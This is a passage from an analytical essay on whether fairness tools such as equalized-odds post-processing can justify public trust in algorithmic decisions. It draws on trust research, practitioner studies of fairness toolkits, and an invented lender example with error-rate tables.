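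Evidence must also be able to lower trust. Jacovi and Miller consider distrust a good outcome when a model cannot keep its contract, because people can then protect themselves. To find out how much trust is warranted, they suggest measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The more trust changes with the model, the more of it is warranted.

Suppose the invented lender ran this experiment by switching off the correction without telling applicants. Decisions for Group B would not change, so applicants in that group would have no reason to trust the lender less. If an independent auditor published the lender's error rates every quarter, their trust could fall when the gap reappeared. The correction would be the same in both cases, but applicants' trust could respond to its removal only if the audit were published.

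An audit can support trust in a model only if the test is sound. Jacovi and Miller describe trust based on a model's test results as, in essence, trust in the evaluation method. They list three requirements: the test data must be accurate and representative, conditions must not change much afterwards, and the metric must match the contract. These requirements can go unmet in practice, as happened with the American health algorithm and Amsterdam's welfare model.

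### The case for counting fairness tools

Toreini and colleagues sort "trust-enhancing" technologies into four classes: fairness, explainability, auditability and safety. They put Hardt and colleagues' method in the fairness class. They argue that people withhold trust partly because they fear that an algorithm will discriminate, so a technique that prevents discrimination removes a reason for distrust. They also describe fair outcomes as a structural assurance, meaning a safeguard, such as a contract or regulation, that makes it reasonable to rely on a service.

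This is a good argument that fairness is part of trustworthiness. It is hard to see why someone should trust a lender that wrongly refuses their group more often than others. The argument gives less support to any particular tool. Toreini and colleagues judged how strongly fairness tools affect trust from their own understanding of the technologies, not from an experiment. They also treat accuracy as essential to trustworthiness, so by their standard, a correction that makes a model less accurate weakens one of the grounds for trusting it.

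Toreini and colleagues argue that an improvement made early in a model's development affects users' trust only once those users can see it. Users might notice better results themselves, but the researchers think they would more likely learn of the improvement from a news article or long-term statistics. Two of the researchers, Toreini and Van Moorsel, later helped design Fairness as a Service, which publishes counts that anyone can check. That system is a better candidate for a trust mechanism than the equalized odds correction alone, because it provides some of the visibility that the correction lacks.

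The Alan Turing Institute lists equalized-odds post-processing in a catalogue of assurance techniques. In engineering, assurance usually means building a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated goal. A bank might argue that its lending is fair because its data are sound, its error rates are similar across groups, staff follow a written policy and applicants can challenge decisions. Equalized-odds post-processing would support the claim about error rates. This view is easier to defend than the claim that fairness tools create trust, because the technique doesn't have to justify trust by itself.

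The catalogue's example describes adjusting a hiring algorithm's thresholds as providing "transparent evidence that the screening process treats all demographics equitably". But the adjustment provides no evidence unless the employer then tests the adjusted algorithm and publishes the results. Equitable treatment also means more than equal error rates. The same entry warns that similar individuals may get inconsistent decisions, which a transparent employer would also have to disclose.

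### The case for looking at institutions

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that this way of thinking does not fit the general public. Toreini and colleagues' model follows a person who forms a belief about a system, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. Most people cannot do any of these things with the algorithms that affect them. They lack the expertise to assess a model and may not know that an organization is using one. They also rarely get to choose. A loan applicant is subject to the bank's model without being its user, and switching banks may not help if the competitor uses similar software.

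If people cannot refuse to do business with a company, their distrust puts little pressure on it to improve. Knowles and Richards therefore think that public trust has to rest on the wider system of rules and enforcement around AI. People need to know that someone with the right skills can examine each model and has the authority to act on what they find, even if they don't understand the model themselves.

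Knowles and Richards take their account of how institutions earn trust from the sociologist Anthony Giddens. People need signs they can interpret, such as a doctor's white coat. They need to see that the institution has norms and punishes those who break them. The people who enforce the norms need real power, with checks on how they use it. Fairness metrics might become such signs if auditors agreed on what the metrics mean. The other two requirements depend on law and government, and changing a threshold cannot supply them.

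This account implies that companies could weaken public trust in AI by advertising their fairness work. Knowles and Richards list purely technical reassurances and a proliferation of companies certifying themselves among the behaviors that weaken it. A lender that announced its own test had found a gap of zero would be offering a technical reassurance and certifying itself. Knowles and Richards do not test this claim, and Lima and colleagues' bail experiment provides some evidence against it. A plain statement that an algorithm treated groups alike raised trust in that experiment, although participants had no particular reason to doubt the statement.

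In *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) examined how fairness researchers connect their work to trust. They collected 57 papers mentioning trust from a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, about a quarter of the papers it published from 2018 to 2021. For each paper, they recorded who was supposed to trust what, on what basis, with what aim and to what benefit. They often had to infer the answers because the papers did not state them.

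In 10 of the 23 papers on fairness, people were supposed to trust the technology itself. Knowles and colleagues question whether this makes sense for people who are subject to a model's decisions, since they usually cannot judge the model and may not see it at work. They think more of the papers should have considered trust in the structures that oversee a model. They also found that the papers typically aimed to gain people's trust, and valued trust because it would encourage adoption, but rarely connected the two ideas. Some of the papers warned that audits based on statistical metrics could create unwarranted trust by drawing attention away from deeper inequalities.

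The research gap extends beyond one conference. In *Trust in AI*, Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) reviewed 329 papers. They listed 53 under explainability, transparency and interpretability, nine under fairness and five under accountability.

The institutional argument is right that a hidden correction cannot by itself justify public trust, but affected people may be able to judge more than it assumes. The welfare recipients and advocates on Amsterdam's Participation Council did not need to calculate error rates to object that scoring every applicant was disproportionate. Trust in institutions can also be unwarranted. If a regulator never looks at a bank's records, an applicant who relies on the regulator's approval is no better protected than one who relies on the bank's website.

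Researchers also disagree about whether relying on enforcement is trust at all. Dietz and Den Hartog describe "deterrence-based trust", in which someone feels safe because regulation limits what the other party can do, and they class it as a form of distrust. An applicant in this position may trust the regulator while distrusting the bank, which could be enough if they only want a fair decision.

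### How practitioners use the toolkits

Even an auditor has to rely on the people who choose the groups, outcomes and metrics. Deng and colleagues watched 11 industry practitioners try to use fairness toolkits. All had encountered fairness problems at work, but none had used a toolkit before. Each built a model to decide which Portuguese secondary school students needed extra tutoring, then explored Fairlearn and AIF360 for half an hour and tried to apply one of them.

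The toolkits influenced how some participants defined the problem. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a yes or no after finding that the toolkits supported this better. That choice can affect who gets help, because a yes-or-no label treats a student who narrowly misses the cut-off the same as one who is doing very well.

Nine of the participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features, the approach that Hardt and colleagues had rejected. When writing code, most participants copied examples directly from the toolkits' tutorials. Only one tried to work out what a particular metric or choice of sensitive feature would mean for the students.

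The participants were using unfamiliar software under time pressure, so they may do better with practice. Several said they would also look for an example to copy in their normal work. In an accompanying survey, 14 of 24 respondents agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Of 31 respondents, 5 said their organization had a defined process for fairness, 15 said it did not, and 11 were unsure. The survey recruited people with an interest in the subject, and many dropped out, so these figures do not describe the industry as a whole.

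One participant's reaction closely resembled Jacovi and Miller's example of the attractive interface. The participant felt uncomfortable with Fairlearn because they could not see what it was doing to the data, but they immediately felt more at ease after seeing a dashboard with charts. Their trust was at least partly warranted if the charts helped them check the model's errors, but not if they were reassured merely because there were charts.

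Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, interviewed 30 practitioners as they worked on predicting hospital readmissions. The ten who had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness rarely thought about it during this task, but after a tutorial on a fairness toolkit, they discussed unfair outputs, compared metrics and looked for remedies in a second task. This is evidence in favor of toolkits, because developers won't correct unfair outputs if they never look for them.

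But 12 of the 30 took the toolkits at face value. They calculated every available metric without considering what each one meant, and declared a model satisfactory when it reached values that they had often picked arbitrarily. Experience made a large difference:

| Experience with algorithmic fairness | Practitioners | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| Some | 9 | 4 |
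| Extensive | 11 | 2 |

One practitioner said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox". Balayn and colleagues found that software was not the main cause of differences in how carefully practitioners handled fairness. All ten practitioners who had learned about fairness from researchers or from colleagues in other disciplines chose metrics to suit the task, but half of those who had learned mainly from code did not. The interviews cannot prove that learning from other people made practitioners more careful, because careful practitioners may seek those people out. *Harmful Impacts of ML*, also based on 30 interviews, found no common standard in developers' concerns about harm or in how they dealt with it.

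Better documentation might help. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) summarizes earlier interviews in which practitioners asked for more teaching material inside the toolkits. But in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues point out that resources written for every purpose can lack the detail needed for a particular use. A tutorial on equalizing error rates cannot establish whether missed payments are a good measure of creditworthiness among a particular bank's customers.

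The charge of box-ticking applies more to organizations than to post-processing, which works the same way whatever the user's motives. But box-ticking still makes fairness tools weaker evidence, because an outsider who reads that a model "passed" cannot tell whether the developer chose the metric after talking to people who know the subject or copied it from an unrelated example.

### Disclosure, audit and continuous management

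Defenders of fairness tools can accept most of these criticisms and reply that the tools support trust indirectly, without requiring the public to understand equalized odds. A bank that measures its error rates can disclose them, an auditor can compare them with the records, and an applicant or a court can use them to challenge a decision.

Knowles and Richards make a version of this argument. They want developers to write model documentation that outside auditors can use, with standard statistical evidence for criteria such as fairness and notes on the context. They also propose a collection of precedents, similar to case law, showing which systems regulators had judged trustworthy and why. Lawsuits by members of the public would add to this collection. The model documentation could include an equalized-odds test and explain why the developer chose that criterion.

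They also distinguish the model from the system around it. A biased model can be part of a trustworthy system if people reliably compensate for the bias, and a system can fail even if its model works perfectly. An auditor who checks only the corrected output could therefore wrongly trust or distrust the system.

Liability could strengthen the evidence by penalizing misleading claims. If a bank has to compensate applicants when its published error rates turn out to be false, those figures deserve more confidence than a voluntary statement with no consequences. But liability helps only if applicants can find out that something went wrong. Knowles and Richards note that algorithmic discrimination can be so hard to detect that people are less likely to go to court, even where the law would support them.

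The FAIR framework (Fairness Adaptation through AI-augmented Responsiveness), proposed in 2026, addresses the problem that a single test goes out of date. Information systems researcher Jing Tian explained it in an interview with Livingston (2026), published by Penn State University as *Q&A*. Tian and colleagues argue that organizations should manage fairness continuously, as they manage cybersecurity, because ideas of fairness conflict with one another and with goals such as profit, and these conflicts keep changing.

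The framework divides a system into its data, its model and the rules that turn predictions into decisions, which include equalized-odds post-processing. AI agents monitor all three parts for new disparities, and human experts decide which disparities matter. The agents then propose and test changes, which humans approve or reject. A central team sets minimum standards for monitoring, documentation and accountability across the organization. Each team adapts these standards to its own decisions, with more human oversight where the stakes are higher.

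This would improve on a correction that an engineer fits once and forgets. At the invented lender, regular checks could catch a gap that reopened because the population had changed, as far as the available outcome data allowed. The comparison with cybersecurity is limited, though, because security teams mostly agree on what counts as a break-in, while Tian starts from the premise that people disagree about what counts as unfair. Frequent adjustments could also make decisions less predictable, since two people with identical applications might get different answers a month apart.

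The framework also leaves the company to set the standards and approve the changes itself, although Tian recommends seeking feedback from employees, users and others. By Knowles and Richards' reasoning, the framework could make the company more trustworthy without giving the public much reason to believe that it is. Publishing the monitoring records, or giving a regulator access to them, would help to provide that reason.

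### What a refused applicant, a regulator and the lender learn

Suppose the invented lender equalizes its error rates and does not announce it. The table shows what the change means for people it refuses.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants who get a refusal | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusals that are mistakes | 18% | 27% | 27% |
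| Refusals that cancel the model's approval at random | 0% | 13% | 0% |

A refused applicant in group B learns nothing about whether the lender has made the correction, because a refusal was equally likely without it. In group A, a refusal is weak evidence that the lender has made it. A creditworthy applicant in group A who initially thought the correction was as likely as not should now put its probability at 60 per cent (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2)). The applicant would be treating a wrongful refusal as evidence that the lender had become fairer between groups.

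If the lender announces that its error rates are equal, applicants learn something about how it treats each group on average, but not why it refused them or whether it made a mistake. A full explanation might reduce trust among applicants in group A, where about one refusal in eight would come from a lottery rather than the applicant's record.

A refused applicant most needs a reason for the decision and a way to challenge it. Appeals can be compatible with equalized odds if they rely on new information. Suppose reviewers found and reversed half of the mistaken refusals in each group without approving any future defaulters. The true positive rate would rise from 70 to 85 per cent in both groups, and the false positive rate would stay at 20 per cent. If reviewers only restored the model's original approvals, they would undo the post-processing correction, so the lender would have to monitor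 appeal results by group.

A regulator that receives the lender's test report learns that the gap was zero on the records the lender chose. To judge what the correction achieved, the regulator also needs the error rates from before the change, which would show that the lender had closed the gap by making group A worse off. It needs evidence about whether refused applicants would have repaid, staff's final decisions, and a way to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. It also needs a legal standard for which gaps are acceptable, and the power to order changes.

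The report would also show the regulator that the lender applies different rules to people in different groups. If the groups are defined by race, an American lender would be documenting what may well be unlawful disparate treatment. Even a well-intentioned lender therefore has a reason not to disclose the correction, which undermines the reply that fairness tools support trust through disclosure. Regulators could reduce this problem by stating which corrections they accept, but they cannot approve a practice that the law prohibits.

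The lender learns the most, because its engineers find out that the model is less accurate for group B, how much profit the correction costs, and what better data would now be worth. These figures could persuade managers to pay for it. The correction does not show why the model performs worse for group B, so the lender would need people who understand that group's finances and credit records to investigate. It would also need to track outcomes and give someone responsibility for acting on them and the authority to withdraw the model if the gap returned.
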